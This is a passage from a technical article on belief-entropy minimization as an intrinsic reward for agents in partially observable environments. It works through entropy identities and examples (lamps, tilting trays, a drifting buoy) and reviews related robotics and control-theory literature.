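# Minimizing belief entropy about the hidden state of the world as an intrinsic objective

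## Hidden states, beliefs and the entropies an agent can minimize

Belief entropy minimization is an objective for an artificial agent that sees only part of its environment. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, and it earns more reward the more that distribution concentrates on a single state. The objective doesn't include a task, such as raising a score or reaching a destination, but pursuing it can still lead the agent to do a lot. The agent can become more certain by going to look, or by changing the world so that there is less to be uncertain about, for example by shutting a door so that whatever is in the room stays there. Roboticists, reinforcement-learning researchers and theoretical neuroscientists have each arrived at some version of this idea, but they use overlapping terms for quantities that reward quite different behaviour, so the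 definitions matter more than usual.

### The process and the belief

The usual mathematical setting is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) call a POMDP without a reward a controlled hidden Markov process. At each step $t$, the world is in a hidden state $s_t$ and the agent takes an action $a_t$. A transition rule $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The agent never sees the state. It receives an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image, and an observation rule $O(o_t \mid s_t)$ gives the probability of each observation in a given state.

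One observation is rarely enough to identify the hidden state, since two stretches of corridor can look identical. So the agent keeps a belief $b_t(s)$, the probability that the hidden state is $s$ given all its observations and actions so far. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) explain in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that an agent that computes its belief correctly can discard the history, because the history contains no further information about the current state.

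The agent updates its belief in two steps. First it predicts, pushing the old belief through the transition rule:

$$\bar b_{t+1}(s') = \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

Then it corrects. It multiplies the predicted probability of each state by the probability of the new observation in that state, and rescales so that everything sums to one (this is Bayes' rule):

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{O(o_{t+1} \mid s')\,\bar b_{t+1}(s')}{\sum_{s''} O(o_{t+1} \mid s'')\,\bar b_{t+1}(s'')}$$

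Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of an agent in a corridor of four cells in a row, the third of which contains a star. The agent can tell whether it is on the star, but the other three cells look alike. When it tries to move east, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west; if a wall blocks the way, it stays put. It starts out equally likely to be in cell 1, 2 or 4. After it tries to move east, the prediction step gives probabilities of 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3 for the four cells. The agent sees no star, so the correction step sets the probability of cell 3 to zero and rescales the others, giving 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second attempt to move east, again with no star, the belief is 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly confident that it is at the east end, although it has never seen the star.

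### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Shannon entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another:

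$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

If $p$ is the nine-in-ten coin and $q$ is the fair one, the divergence is 0.53 bits. Swapping them gives 0.74 bits, so the order matters.

Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one thing on learning another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average entropy of $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. A sensor that reports a fair coin toss correctly nine times in ten carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the toss.

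The value 0.53 appears twice because a distribution's divergence from the uniform distribution equals the maximum possible entropy minus the distribution's own entropy. Rewarding low belief entropy therefore also rewards moving far from a uniform belief, which represents total ignorance. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) describes this reward as an information gain that is always measured from a uniform belief.

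In the corridor, the starting belief has an entropy of 1.58 bits. The unreliable move raises it to 1.83, and seeing an ordinary cell lowers it to 1.37. Seeing the star, which had a probability of one in three, would have lowered it to zero. Averaged over both outcomes, the entropy after looking is 0.91 bits, an expected drop of 0.92 bits from the predicted belief to the corrected one. This expected drop is the information gain, which is also the mutual information between the hidden state and the coming observation.

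The step east both moved the agent and gave it information. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the POMDP framework does not distinguish between acting to change the world and acting to learn about it, because in general every action does some of each. The distinction is sharp in some special settings. In active feature acquisition, the problem of choosing which measurements to pay for before making a prediction, actions reveal facts about a case but never alter it, so the agent can become more certain only by observing. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025) calls this a passive environment.

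### Intrinsic rewards

A reinforcement-learning agent learns, by trial and error, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes its reward. This reward is usually extrinsic, meaning that it encodes a task someone has set, such as scoring points in a game. An intrinsic reward has no such outside source. The idea comes from psychology, where intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own satisfaction. *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the machine version as a reward signal that can depend on the agent's internal representations and its model of the world. Most systems combine the two kinds of reward, and *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) gives a weighted sum as the common method. The agents considered here use only the intrinsic reward.

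The plainest example is the certainty reward, which Rhinehart and colleagues define as minus the belief entropy at each step:

$$r_t = -H(b_t)$$

An agent with this reward in the four-cell corridor receives −1.37 after its first move and −1.08 after its second. Kaelbling and colleagues intended the star to be the goal, but for the certainty agent it is only a landmark, useful because no other cell looks like it.

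The designer, not the agent, chooses this intrinsic objective, and the designer's choices also shape what counts as the hidden state. In practice, the agent rarely has the true transition and observation rules, so it learns a world model from experience and uses that model to compute its belief. A feature that the model leaves out therefore adds nothing to the agent's belief entropy, however erratic that feature is.

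### Quantities that sound alike

Papers on this subject use at least five measures of uncertainty. Below, $\bar b_t$ is the predicted belief, $d$ is the distribution of hidden states averaged over an episode, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the world model.

| Quantity | In symbols | Small when |
|---|---|---|
| Observation entropy | $H(o)$ | the sensors receive predictable or monotonous input |
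| Belief entropy | $H(b_t)$ | the agent knows the current hidden state, whether or not that state is changing |
| Information gain | $H(\bar b_t) - \mathbb{E}[H(b_t)]$ | the observation is uninformative, or the agent already knew |
| Visitation entropy | $H(d)$ | the hidden state stays much the same over time |
| Parameter uncertainty | $H(\theta)$, given the data so far | the agent has learned the rules by which the world changes |

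Observation entropy can be completely unrelated to the hidden state. *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs* (Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme case of a sensor that returns the same reading in every state, so observation entropy is always zero. *How to Explore with Belief* (Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues, 2024) describes the opposite mismatch, in which a rescue robot searching rough ground collects very varied images by swivelling its camera while covering no ground. Both papers concern agents that maximize entropy in order to explore, but the mismatch is just as much of a problem for an agent that minimizes it. An agent can also become certain of a state without observing it directly. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues) notes that a searcher can know where a hidden object is without having seen it, by ruling out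 every other place.

Belief entropy and information gain are easier to confuse, but an agent can gain information and still end up less certain than it was at the start. Rhinehart and colleagues point out that this can happen when an agent sets off a chaotic event and then understands only part of the outcome. Suppose an agent knows exactly where a ball is, kicks it so that it could be in any of eight places, and then catches a glimpse that narrows the eight to two. The glimpse provides 2 bits of information, but the agent's belief entropy has risen from 0 to 1 bit. A reward for information gain therefore encourages the kick, while the certainty reward penalizes it.

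Visitation entropy is the entropy of the distribution of states visited over time. If an animal walks a fixed circuit of four fields, spending equal time in each, and the agent can always see it, belief entropy is zero at every step but visitation entropy is 2 bits. An agent that cannot see the state has to estimate visitation entropy from its beliefs, so its uncertainty also raises the estimate. Zamboni and colleagues call this the hallucination problem in *How to Explore with Belief*. Their exploring agent could score well by making itself unsure where it was, so they added a penalty on belief entropy to prevent this.

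Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the rules of the world, which is different from uncertainty about its current state. An agent can know how goats wander without knowing where a particular goat is. Rhinehart and colleagues keep the two apart by using a separate exploration policy to collect experience where the world model is poor.

### The goat

The same paper illustrates the competing incentives with an imagined outdoor scene: some trees, a goat, changeable weather, and an agent with a limited field of view. The agent chops down a tree. Meanwhile, the goat wanders out of sight, and the agent's belief about the goat's position becomes less certain.

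An agent that minimizes the entropy of its next observation has no incentive to track where the goat went. It does best by staying where it sees the least unpredictable activity from plants, animals and weather, and by looking away if the goat reappears. Rhinehart and colleagues find this objective unsatisfying because an agent can achieve it just by avoiding whatever is unpredictable.

An agent that minimizes belief entropy is uncertain at every step while a goat is out of sight, so it finds the goat and then keeps it in view. The goat's movement doesn't raise belief entropy as long as the agent can tell where the goat is.

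Watching the goat is not enough for an agent that minimizes visitation entropy, because a goat roaming in plain view still occupies many positions over time. This agent builds a fence around the goat. In the paper's example, it then builds a house, which gives it an area where the weather hardly changes.

The scene is a thought experiment, and its middle case is not fully settled. Rhinehart and colleagues write in their introduction that an agent minimizing belief entropy will also act to make its surroundings predictable, but elsewhere in the paper they say that simply collecting informative observations satisfies the same objective. Both claims can be true, depending on the world the agent is in. Watching may be enough when there is one goat and nothing else to track. But if there are two goats that drift apart, an agent that can face only one way will always be losing track of one of them.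 Building a fence then helps reduce its uncertainty, even though the reward has no term for keeping goats still.

### Origins

The earliest work on this objective was in robotics. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) traces active information gathering, in which acquiring information is part of the system's own objective, to Ruzena Bajcsy's 1988 paper "Active perception". *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Reward* (2020) also cites a robotics paper, "Active mobile robot localization by entropy minimization". In 2010 Araya-López and colleagues gave planning theory a general form for such problems, with rewards that depend directly on the belief. A separate literature grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle. Its agents choose actions by expected free energy, which *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active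 Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) formulates as a combination of information gain and a preference for certain observations. The 2021 paper by Rhinehart and colleagues drew on both lines of work and on surprise-minimizing reinforcement learning, an earlier method for agents in unstable environments. Its information-capture agent learned a world model from camera images and trained without extrinsic reward.

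## Three ways to make a belief sharper

An agent's belief entropy can change twice in each step, first when the world's state changes and then when the next observation arrives. On average, the observation lowers the entropy by the information gain. The state change can raise or lower it. In the four-cell corridor, the unreliable step east raised it. Three reliable steps east would have reduced it to zero, even with the agent's sensor off, because the agent would be at the east wall wherever it had started.

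### An identity for one step

The chain rule of entropy makes this exact. The uncertainty about two things together equals the uncertainty about one of them, plus whatever uncertainty about the other remains once the first is known. It doesn't matter which one comes first. Applied in both orders to the present state and the next state, the rule gives:

$$H(s_t) + H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t) \;=\; H(s_t, s_{t+1}) \;=\; H(s_{t+1}) + H(s_t \mid s_{t+1})$$

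All of these entropies follow from the agent's belief $b_t$ and its chosen action $a_t$. So $H(s_t)$ is the present belief entropy, and $H(s_{t+1})$ is the entropy of the predicted belief. Rearranging gives:

$$H(\bar b_{t+1}) = H(b_t) + N_t - M_t, \qquad N_t = H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t), \quad M_t = H(s_t \mid s_{t+1})$$

The process noise $N_t$ measures how unpredictable the next state would be to someone who knew the present state exactly. The merging term $M_t$ measures how unsure someone who knew the next state would be about which state came before. If two possible states lead to the same next state, the difference between them no longer adds to the agent's uncertainty about the current state.

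The observation then removes the information gain, $G_{t+1}$:

$$\mathbb{E}[H(b_{t+1})] = H(b_t) + N_t - M_t - G_{t+1}$$

Expected next belief entropy equals present belief entropy plus process noise, minus merging, minus information gain. An agent can affect each of the last three terms. It can reduce process noise by wedging a door or moving to a quieter place. It can increase merging by forcing many possible states into one, and it can gain information by looking.

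The expectation matters because a single observation can leave an agent less certain than before. Williams (2007), in *Information Theoretic Sensor Management*, gives a family of examples. In one, a state is 0 with probability 15/16 and otherwise equally likely to be any of sixteen other values. A sensor reveals only whether the state is 0. The entropy starts at 0.59 bits. A reading of "not 0" raises it to 4 bits, but this happens with probability only 1/16, so the expected entropy after a reading is 0.25 bits.

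### Two lamps

Take two lamps, A and B, each of which switches itself from on to off or from off to on with probability 0.2 per step. A lamp of this kind produces 0.722 bits of process noise per step. The agent starts with no idea whether either lamp is on, so its belief entropy is 2 bits. In each step it can do one of two things:

- look at one lamp, which shows the lamp's state after any flip in that step;
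- clamp one lamp, which holds it in its present state from then on but shows the agent nothing.

Suppose the agent only looks, alternating between the lamps. After the first look it knows A and has 1 bit of uncertainty about B. After the second it knows B, but A has had one chance to flip since the agent saw it, which leaves 0.722 bits. The agent's belief entropy then stays at 0.722 bits, because after each later look it has just seen one lamp and saw the other a step ago.

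Clamping makes a different plan possible: look at A, clamp A, look at B, clamp B. The identity accounts for each step, in bits:

| Step | Action | Entropy before | Process noise | Merging | Information gain | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look at A | 2 | 1.444 | 1.444 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Clamp A | 1 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Look at B | 1 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Clamp B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

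Noise and merging cancel in every row, even though nobody is forcing states together, because a random flip causes both. It makes the next state harder to predict from the present one, and the present state harder to recover from the next. When the agent has no idea whether a lamp is on, these effects are equal, so the flip leaves its uncertainty unchanged. Flips increase uncertainty only when the agent already knows something about the lamp. The agent that keeps looking knows something at every step, and once it has settled into its routine, its entropy after each step is 0.72 + 1.44 (noise) − 0.54 (merging) − 0.90 (observation) = 0.72.

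The certainty reward scores a plan by the sum of the belief entropy after each step, with lower totals being better. Over the first two steps, looking totals 1.722 bits and look-and-clamp totals 2. Look-and-clamp is better from the third step on, when the totals are 2.444 and 2. By the tenth step they are about 7.5 and still 2. An agent that minimized only its entropy one step ahead would never find this advantage, because wherever the two choices differ, looking gives the lower entropy at the next step.

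### Certainty without looking

If the agent knows nothing about whether a lamp is on or off, pressing a reset switch that always turns it off removes 1 bit of uncertainty. The agent hasn't seen anything, so the information gain is zero. The whole bit comes from merging, because "on" and "off" both lead to "off".

A toggle switch, which turns an "on" lamp off and an "off" lamp on, would not sharpen the agent's belief. Its effect is as predictable as the reset switch's, but it keeps the two possibilities separate, so an agent that didn't know the lamp's state before pressing it won't know afterwards. To sharpen its belief this way, the agent needs an action that leads from several possible states to the same one.

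An agent that resets the lamps alternately, without ever looking at either, ends up with 0.722 bits of belief entropy per step, the same as the agent that looks at them alternately. Both agents therefore get the same certainty reward, although the one that looks follows what the lamps do and the one that resets them overrides it.

### Tilting a tray

Robots used merging long before anyone treated it as an intrinsic reward. Mason (1985), in *The Mechanics of Manipulation*, observed that many of a robot arm's operations remove uncertainty about an object's location or shape by purely mechanical means. Erdmann and Mason (1988), in *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation*, then tried to do without sensors. They dropped a flat object into a tray at a random orientation, and an industrial robot tilted the tray. The object slid into walls, along walls and into corners, and some of these movements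 reduced the number of orientations it could have.

For some objects, a particular sequence of tilts leaves only one possible orientation. Erdmann and Mason wrote a planner that searched for such sequences using a simple model of sliding, then ran the resulting programs on the robot. They report in their abstract that "sometimes the programs work". The robot never needs to find out how the object is lying, because the walls turn the object differently depending on its orientation. Erdmann and Mason describe this as replacing enquiries about the environment with mechanical decisions.

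*Gaining Information Without Sensors* (LaValle, 2020) works through a simpler case, a ball in a tray with barriers glued to the floor. Six tilts bring the ball to one known resting place from any starting position. LaValle tracks the set of places where the ball could be, without giving them probabilities, so the plan is guaranteed to work as long as the ball rolls as the model predicts. In the terms used here, the title is slightly inaccurate, because the information gain is zero at every tilt and the belief sharpens only through merging. Even when motion is unpredictable and there are no sensors, uncertainty grows only if noise outweighs merging, and contact with a wall can make merging outweigh noise. LaValle concedes in *Nonprehensile Manipulation* (2020) that the idea may seem absurd at first, since uncertainty seems bound to grow under those conditions.

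Mannam, Volkov and colleagues (2018), in *Sensorless Pose Determination using Randomized Action Sequences*, measured this balance in bits. To find out how much of the effect depended on planning, they replaced the planned tilts with random ones. In simulation, they placed an L-shaped Allen key in a tray at 10,000 random poses (positions and orientations), applied the same 50 tilts to each, and calculated the entropy of the distribution of poses after every tilt. A robot that knew the mechanics and its own tilts, but saw nothing, would hold this distribution as its belief.

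They repeated this for 43 random tilt sequences. In 29 of them, the entropy reached zero, meaning all 10,000 keys finished in the same cell of the grid used to record poses. The grid had only 64 cells, so the keys didn't necessarily lie in exactly the same place. The fastest random sequence took eight tilts, while Erdmann and Mason's planned sequence took five. Entropy fell most on the first tilt, which moved a key that could have been anywhere in the tray to one of the tray's edges.

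Process noise worked against this. Mannam and colleagues tested the eight-tilt sequence with friction that varied across the tray floor. The entropy reached zero on 10 of the 13 simulated floors with little variation and on none of the seven with moderate or high variation, though on those seven it still tended to fall over the 50 tilts. They explain that pressing the object against a wall produces order and sliding it over uneven friction produces disorder, which closely matches the terms of the identity. Hard collisions amplify small differences in the starting pose, so the team used them to scramble the key between trials on a real robot.

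In those physical trials, the key started with about 3.9 bits of entropy on an even coarser grid of 27 cells. The entropy fell over the 50 tilts, but the curve was noisy and did not get as low as in simulation. This was partly due to wear, since metal scraping on metal changed the friction during the experiment and limited the team to 500 trials. So the evidence for merging as a mechanism is good, but limited to particular shapes in a particular sort of tray. Mannam and colleagues tested only the Allen key and 15 triangular objects, and they expected symmetrical or concave objects to be harder.

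### Where information gain and certainty part ways

The resetting agent gets a lot of certainty and no information. The opposite is also possible, and adding up the one-step identity over $T$ steps shows why. In expectation:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} G_{t+1} = H(b_0) - H(b_T) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (N_t - M_t)$$

The difference $H(b_0) - H(b_T)$ cannot exceed the agent's initial uncertainty. Over a long run, any information gain beyond that has to come from process noise that merging has not cancelled, so the agent can keep learning about the state of the world only if the world keeps changing in ways the agent can't predict.

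In the lamp example, the agent that keeps looking gains 1 bit from each of its first two looks. It gains 0.904 bits from every later look, because each lamp has had two chances to flip since the agent last saw it. The clamping agent gains 2 bits in total and then nothing. It does far better under the certainty reward, but under a reward for information gain it has removed its own source of further reward.

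Changing the flip probability makes the conflict plainer. These are the long-run figures for an agent that looks at the lamps alternately:

| Flip probability | Information gain per step (bits) | Belief entropy per step (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose the agent could set the flip probability anywhere between 0 and 0.5. An agent rewarded for information gain would choose 0.5, and an agent rewarded for certainty would choose 0. Both choices are correct, because the rewards favor opposite settings even though both sound like "reduce your uncertainty". The difference also appears outside toy examples. In the experiments of Rhinehart and colleagues, the agents rewarded for information gain generally sought out moving objects and watched them without interfering.

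Rhinehart and colleagues describe minimizing belief entropy as equivalent to maximizing expected information gain, although they also warn in the same paper that the two can diverge. For a single step, expected belief entropy is predicted entropy minus information gain, $H(\bar b_{t+1}) - G_{t+1}$. If every available action leads to the same predicted entropy, the action with the highest information gain also has the lowest expected belief entropy. Otherwise the two rankings can differ, and clamps, resets and dials all change the predicted entropy.

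The equivalence typically arises in sensor management. For example, a radar operator chooses which aircraft to point the beam at, but this choice doesn't affect how the aircraft move. Williams shows that in problems like this, minimizing the joint entropy of all the states over a planning window is the same as maximizing the sum of the information gains. The choice of sensor doesn't change how uncertain the states would be without observations, so the only way to lower the joint entropy is to gain more information.

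The word "joint" matters even here. The certainty reward adds up a separate entropy for each step, so it also depends on when the agent learns something. Suppose a lamp never changes, and the agent can look at it either now or one step later. The information gain is 1 bit either way, but the certainty reward is higher if the agent looks now, because waiting adds another step of uncertainty.

The term "information gain" can also cause confusion because some robotics papers use it for the drop in entropy from one updated belief to the next, leaving out the predicted belief in between. Molloy and Nair (2021) point out in *Smoother Entropy for Active State Trajectory Estimation and Obfuscation in POMDPs* that the sum of these drops telescopes to the first belief entropy minus the last. An agent that maximizes "information gain" in this sense is just minimizing its final uncertainty and has no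 reason to turn up the dial.

### The entropy of the whole history

Williams's joint entropy measures uncertainty about the entire path of states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ given all the observations, whereas the certainty reward scores each state separately. Molloy and Nair study the same quantity when actions can change the world as well as the sensors. They call it the smoother entropy, after smoothers, algorithms that use later observations to revise estimates of earlier states. The path matters to someone tracking a suspicious ship, who wants to know where it has been as well as where it is now. It also matters to a robot building a map, which needs its position at each measurement.

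Molloy and Nair show that this path entropy can be written as a sum over steps in three ways. In the present notation, and again in expectation, they are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
H(s_{0:T} \mid \text{observations, actions}) &= H(b_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} N_t - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} G_{t+1} \\
&= \sum_{t=0}^{T} H(b_t) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} I(s_t; s_{t+1}) \\
&= H(b_T) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} M_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line is the initial uncertainty plus all the process noise minus all the information gain. The middle line is the sum of the belief entropies minus the mutual information between each state and the next, computed from the agent's belief at the time. The bottom line is the final belief entropy plus all the merging. Setting the top line equal to the bottom one gives back the summed identity.

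Merging lowers the agent's uncertainty about the present, but here it counts against the agent because it erases the same amount of information about the past. After pressing the reset switch, the agent knows that the lamp is off but has destroyed the evidence of the lamp's earlier state. Looking on alternate steps and resetting on alternate steps both give 0.722 bits of belief entropy per step, so the two agents earn the same certainty reward. In the long run, however, looking adds only 0.539 bits per step to the path entropy, while resetting adds 0.722. The clamping agent adds nothing after its third step.

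The middle line shows that a plain sum of belief entropies doesn't account for how knowing the state at one time can reduce uncertainty about the state at another. The sum is therefore never smaller than the path entropy, and the two are equal only if the states at different times are independent.

Because it ignores these links, a sum of belief entropies can fail to penalize random transitions as long as the agent sees the result afterwards. Suppose an agent has no idea whether a lamp is on. In one version, the lamp stays as it is until the agent looks. In the other, someone sets the lamp by tossing a coin before the agent looks. In both versions, the belief entropy is 1 bit before the look and 0 after it. But if the lamp stayed as it was, the look also reveals its earlier state, so the path entropy is 0. After the coin toss, the earlier state remains unknown, so the path entropy is 1 bit.

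The path entropy penalizes only changes that the agent can't reconstruct from later observations. If the agent sees the lamp clearly at every moment, both measures are zero however randomly the lamp flips. Penalizing changes the agent can see requires a different objective, such as visitation entropy.

An agent can optimize the path entropy by planning with its belief alone, as in an ordinary POMDP. This works because, in the last line of the formula, each step's merging depends only on the current belief and action. Researchers had previously dismissed the path entropy as too difficult to optimize because it involves every past state at once. Molloy and Nair also prove that the resulting costs are concave in the belief, the property that standard POMDP solvers rely on.

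They tried this out in two small simulated worlds. The one in Molloy and Nair (2021), in *Active Trajectory Estimation for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes via Conditional Entropy*, is a row of four cells. An attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8, and a sensor says which half of the row the agent is in, with 80% reliability. The agent makes three decisions and should finish near the east end, so the objective includes a goal as well as an uncertainty term. Averages over 10,000 runs were:

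| Policy | Sum of belief entropies | Path entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize path entropy, plus goal cost | 2.69 | 1.15 |
| Minimize summed belief entropy, plus goal cost | 1.96 | 1.54 |
| Always move east | 2.31 | 1.79 |

Each uncertainty-minimizing policy does best on the measure it minimizes. The policy that minimizes path entropy stays put more often, so that several readings give information about the same cell. It has a higher sum of belief entropies than even the policy that ignores uncertainty and always moves east. This is probably because paths that keep moving east tend to merge at the east wall, which makes the agent's current position easier to guess but its starting point harder to recover.

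The other world, in the *Smoother Entropy* paper, is a four-by-four grid. The agent has ten moves to reach a corner and counts the walls around it with an unreliable sensor. Under the policy that minimizes path entropy, the agent often begins by standing still until it has a good idea of where it is. Under the policy that minimizes summed belief entropy, it typically moves at once and pauses later. Molloy and Nair used the observations to pick the most probable path in each of 5,000 runs. The chosen path was wrong in 49.5% of runs under the path-entropy policy, 51.6% under the summed-entropy policy, and 54.2% under a policy optimized only for reaching the corner.

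These gains are modest, and the path-entropy policy failed to reach the corner 18% of the time, compared with 16% for the summed-entropy policy and 2% for the one that simply headed there. The gap was wider when Molloy and Nair reversed the sign and rewarded the agent for making its path hard to reconstruct, which might be useful for a robot avoiding surveillance. The reconstruction then failed in 62.5% of runs.

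## When the objective produces control and when it does not

The certainty reward can lead an agent to look, intervene, do both or do neither. The result depends on which terms of the one-step entropy identity the agent's actions can change: process noise, merging or information gain.

### Nothing to do, or nothing but looking

If every observation identifies the hidden state, belief entropy is zero at every step, however randomly the state changes. Every policy then earns a total of zero, so the certainty reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one over another.

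Now suppose that the state is hidden but never changes, and that no action can change it. Process noise and merging are both zero, so only information gain can lower belief entropy. The agent may still act forcefully. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study an unknown constant $\theta$ that an agent can measure only by applying an input $u$. The agent then receives the reading $\theta u + e$, where $e$ is noise with variance 1. If the agent's belief about $\theta$ has variance $P$ before the reading, its variance afterwards is

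$$\frac{P}{1 + P u^2}$$

Starting from a variance of 1, an input of 0 changes nothing, an input of 1 halves the variance, and an input of 3 cuts it to 0.1. A certainty agent would therefore apply the strongest input available at every step, even though $\theta$ never moves. The entropy of a continuous quantity can also keep falling below zero. It drops by 1.66 bits with each tenfold cut in variance, so without a limit or penalty on the input, no action is best.

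### A drifting buoy

An agent that minimizes belief entropy has no reason to act in the standard model of a constantly changing world observed through a poor sensor, even though control should matter most in that situation.

Take a buoy that drifts at random along a channel. At each step, the agent can tow it any distance $u_t$ and receives a noisy reading of its position $x_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + v_t$$

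The drift $w_t$ is Gaussian with variance $Q$, and the sensor noise $v_t$ is Gaussian with variance $R$. Everything is linear and Gaussian, so the agent's belief is always a bell curve with some mean and variance. The Kalman filter, the standard method for updating such beliefs, computes the variance in two steps:

$$\bar P_{t+1} = P_t + Q, \qquad P_{t+1} = \frac{\bar P_{t+1}\, R}{\bar P_{t+1} + R}$$

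Drift adds to the variance and the reading reduces it, but the towing distance $u_t$ does not appear in either formula. The entropy of a bell curve depends only on its variance, $H = \tfrac12 \log_2(2\pi e P)$, so towing does not affect belief entropy.

Towing the buoy doesn't reduce the agent's uncertainty about where the buoy is, because the agent knows how far it towed the buoy and moves its estimate by the same distance. If the estimate was 0.8 too high before the tow, it is 0.8 too high afterwards. If the agent tries to tow the buoy back to the middle of the channel, it has to aim using its estimate, so the buoy ends up off-center by the estimate's error. Towing moves every possible position by the same amount, so, like the toggle switch described earlier, it merges none of them.

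Let both noise variances be 1. If the agent starts out almost ignorant, with a variance of 100, its variance after successive readings is 0.990, 0.666, 0.625 and 0.619. It settles at 0.618 whether the agent tows constantly or never. In general, the variance settles where the reading exactly cancels the drift:

$$P = \frac{-Q + \sqrt{Q^2 + 4QR}}{2}$$

Now suppose the agent has two actions that do change the variances. It can switch to a better receiver, which cuts the sensor noise to 0.1, or lower a sea anchor, which cuts the drift to 0.1.

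| Setting | $Q$ | $R$ | Long-run variance | Change in belief entropy (bits) | Information gain per step (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 1 | 1 | 0.618 | – | 0.69 |
| Better receiver | 1 | 0.1 | 0.092 | −1.38 | 1.79 |
| Sea anchor | 0.1 | 1 | 0.270 | −0.60 | 0.23 |

The certainty reward favors both changes. A reward for information gain favors only the better receiver, because the anchor leaves less to find out.

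### Scarce sensing, long horizons and the price of acting

The anchor reduces belief entropy more when the sensor is noisier. With sensor noise of 0.01, cutting the drift from 1 to 0.1 lowers long-run belief entropy by only 0.06 bits, because the agent already sees the buoy almost perfectly. The reduction is 0.60 bits with sensor noise of 1 and 0.81 bits with sensor noise of 100.

Limited attention has a similar effect, but an agent may need to control only part of the world. In the two-lamp example, clamping one lamp is enough because the agent can then watch the other at every step. If each clamp carried a penalty, the agent would use only one.

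The planning horizon matters because the two actions take effect at different speeds. Suppose the agent's variance has settled at 0.618 and it can make either improvement once. The better receiver lowers entropy by 1.36 bits on the next step and by nearly as much on every later one. The anchor lowers it by only 0.28 bits on the next step, because most of the agent's uncertainty comes from drift that has already happened. The anchor's reduction grows to 0.43 bits on the second step and 0.51 on the third, and eventually levels off at 0.60.

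If each improvement carries a penalty equivalent to 3 bits, the receiver offsets it in three steps and the anchor in seven. An agent that plans five steps ahead would choose the receiver but would reject the anchor if that were the only improvement available. Planning further ahead therefore tends to favor control, while a larger penalty for acting works against it.

### The dual effect

Towing the buoy changes its position but not how well the agent will know that position, so it lacks what control theorists call a dual effect. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, traces the idea to A. A. Feldbaum, who observed in 1960 that a controller of an uncertain process must both steer it and probe it to learn how to steer better.

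In 1974 Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse made this precise. They defined control as having no dual effect of second order if past actions do not affect the covariance of the estimation error, given the observations. (For a single quantity, the covariance is the variance.) *Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control* (Rabi, Ramesh and Johansson, 2014) generalizes this definition by comparing any two control policies. Bar-Shalom and Tse's version is the special case in which one policy applies no control.

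A crude sensor is enough to create a dual effect. In an example from Rabi and colleagues, a state starts at 2, the controller shifts it by a chosen amount, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 is added. The sensor reports only whether the result is below −1.6, between −1.6 and 1.6, or above 1.6. If the controller aims for 0, the sensor almost always gives the middle report, and the average error variance is about 0.41. Aiming for 1.6 makes two reports equally likely and cuts the error variance to about 0.18. A certainty agent would therefore aim for the threshold, which is a poor choice if the goal is to keep the state at zero.

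Most of this literature gives the controller a task, usually to keep a state near zero with little control effort. In the standard linear problem, the optimal policy for a controller with no dual effect is to act as if its estimate were the true state, which is called certainty equivalence. Bar-Shalom and Tse argued that this policy is optimal only when there is no dual effect. Wang and colleagues report that Derpich and Yüksel later found an error in the argument for this claim and gave a counterexample.

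A controller with a task can also be indifferent to information it could get. Wang and colleagues work out which future costs cause this indifference when the belief is a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $P$. One example is $m^2 + P$. A reading that will shrink $P$ also makes the next $m$ less predictable, which raises the expected value of $m^2$ by the same amount, so the expected cost stays the same. Belief entropy depends only on $P$, so an agent that minimizes it benefits from every such reading.

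A general incentive to reduce uncertainty may needlessly hurt performance on a task, as Messerer, Baumgärtner and Diehl (2022) warn in *A dual-control effect preserving formulation for nonlinear output-feedback stochastic model predictive control*. Their controller explores only as far as doing so lowers its expected cost.

### Adding to the state or multiplying it

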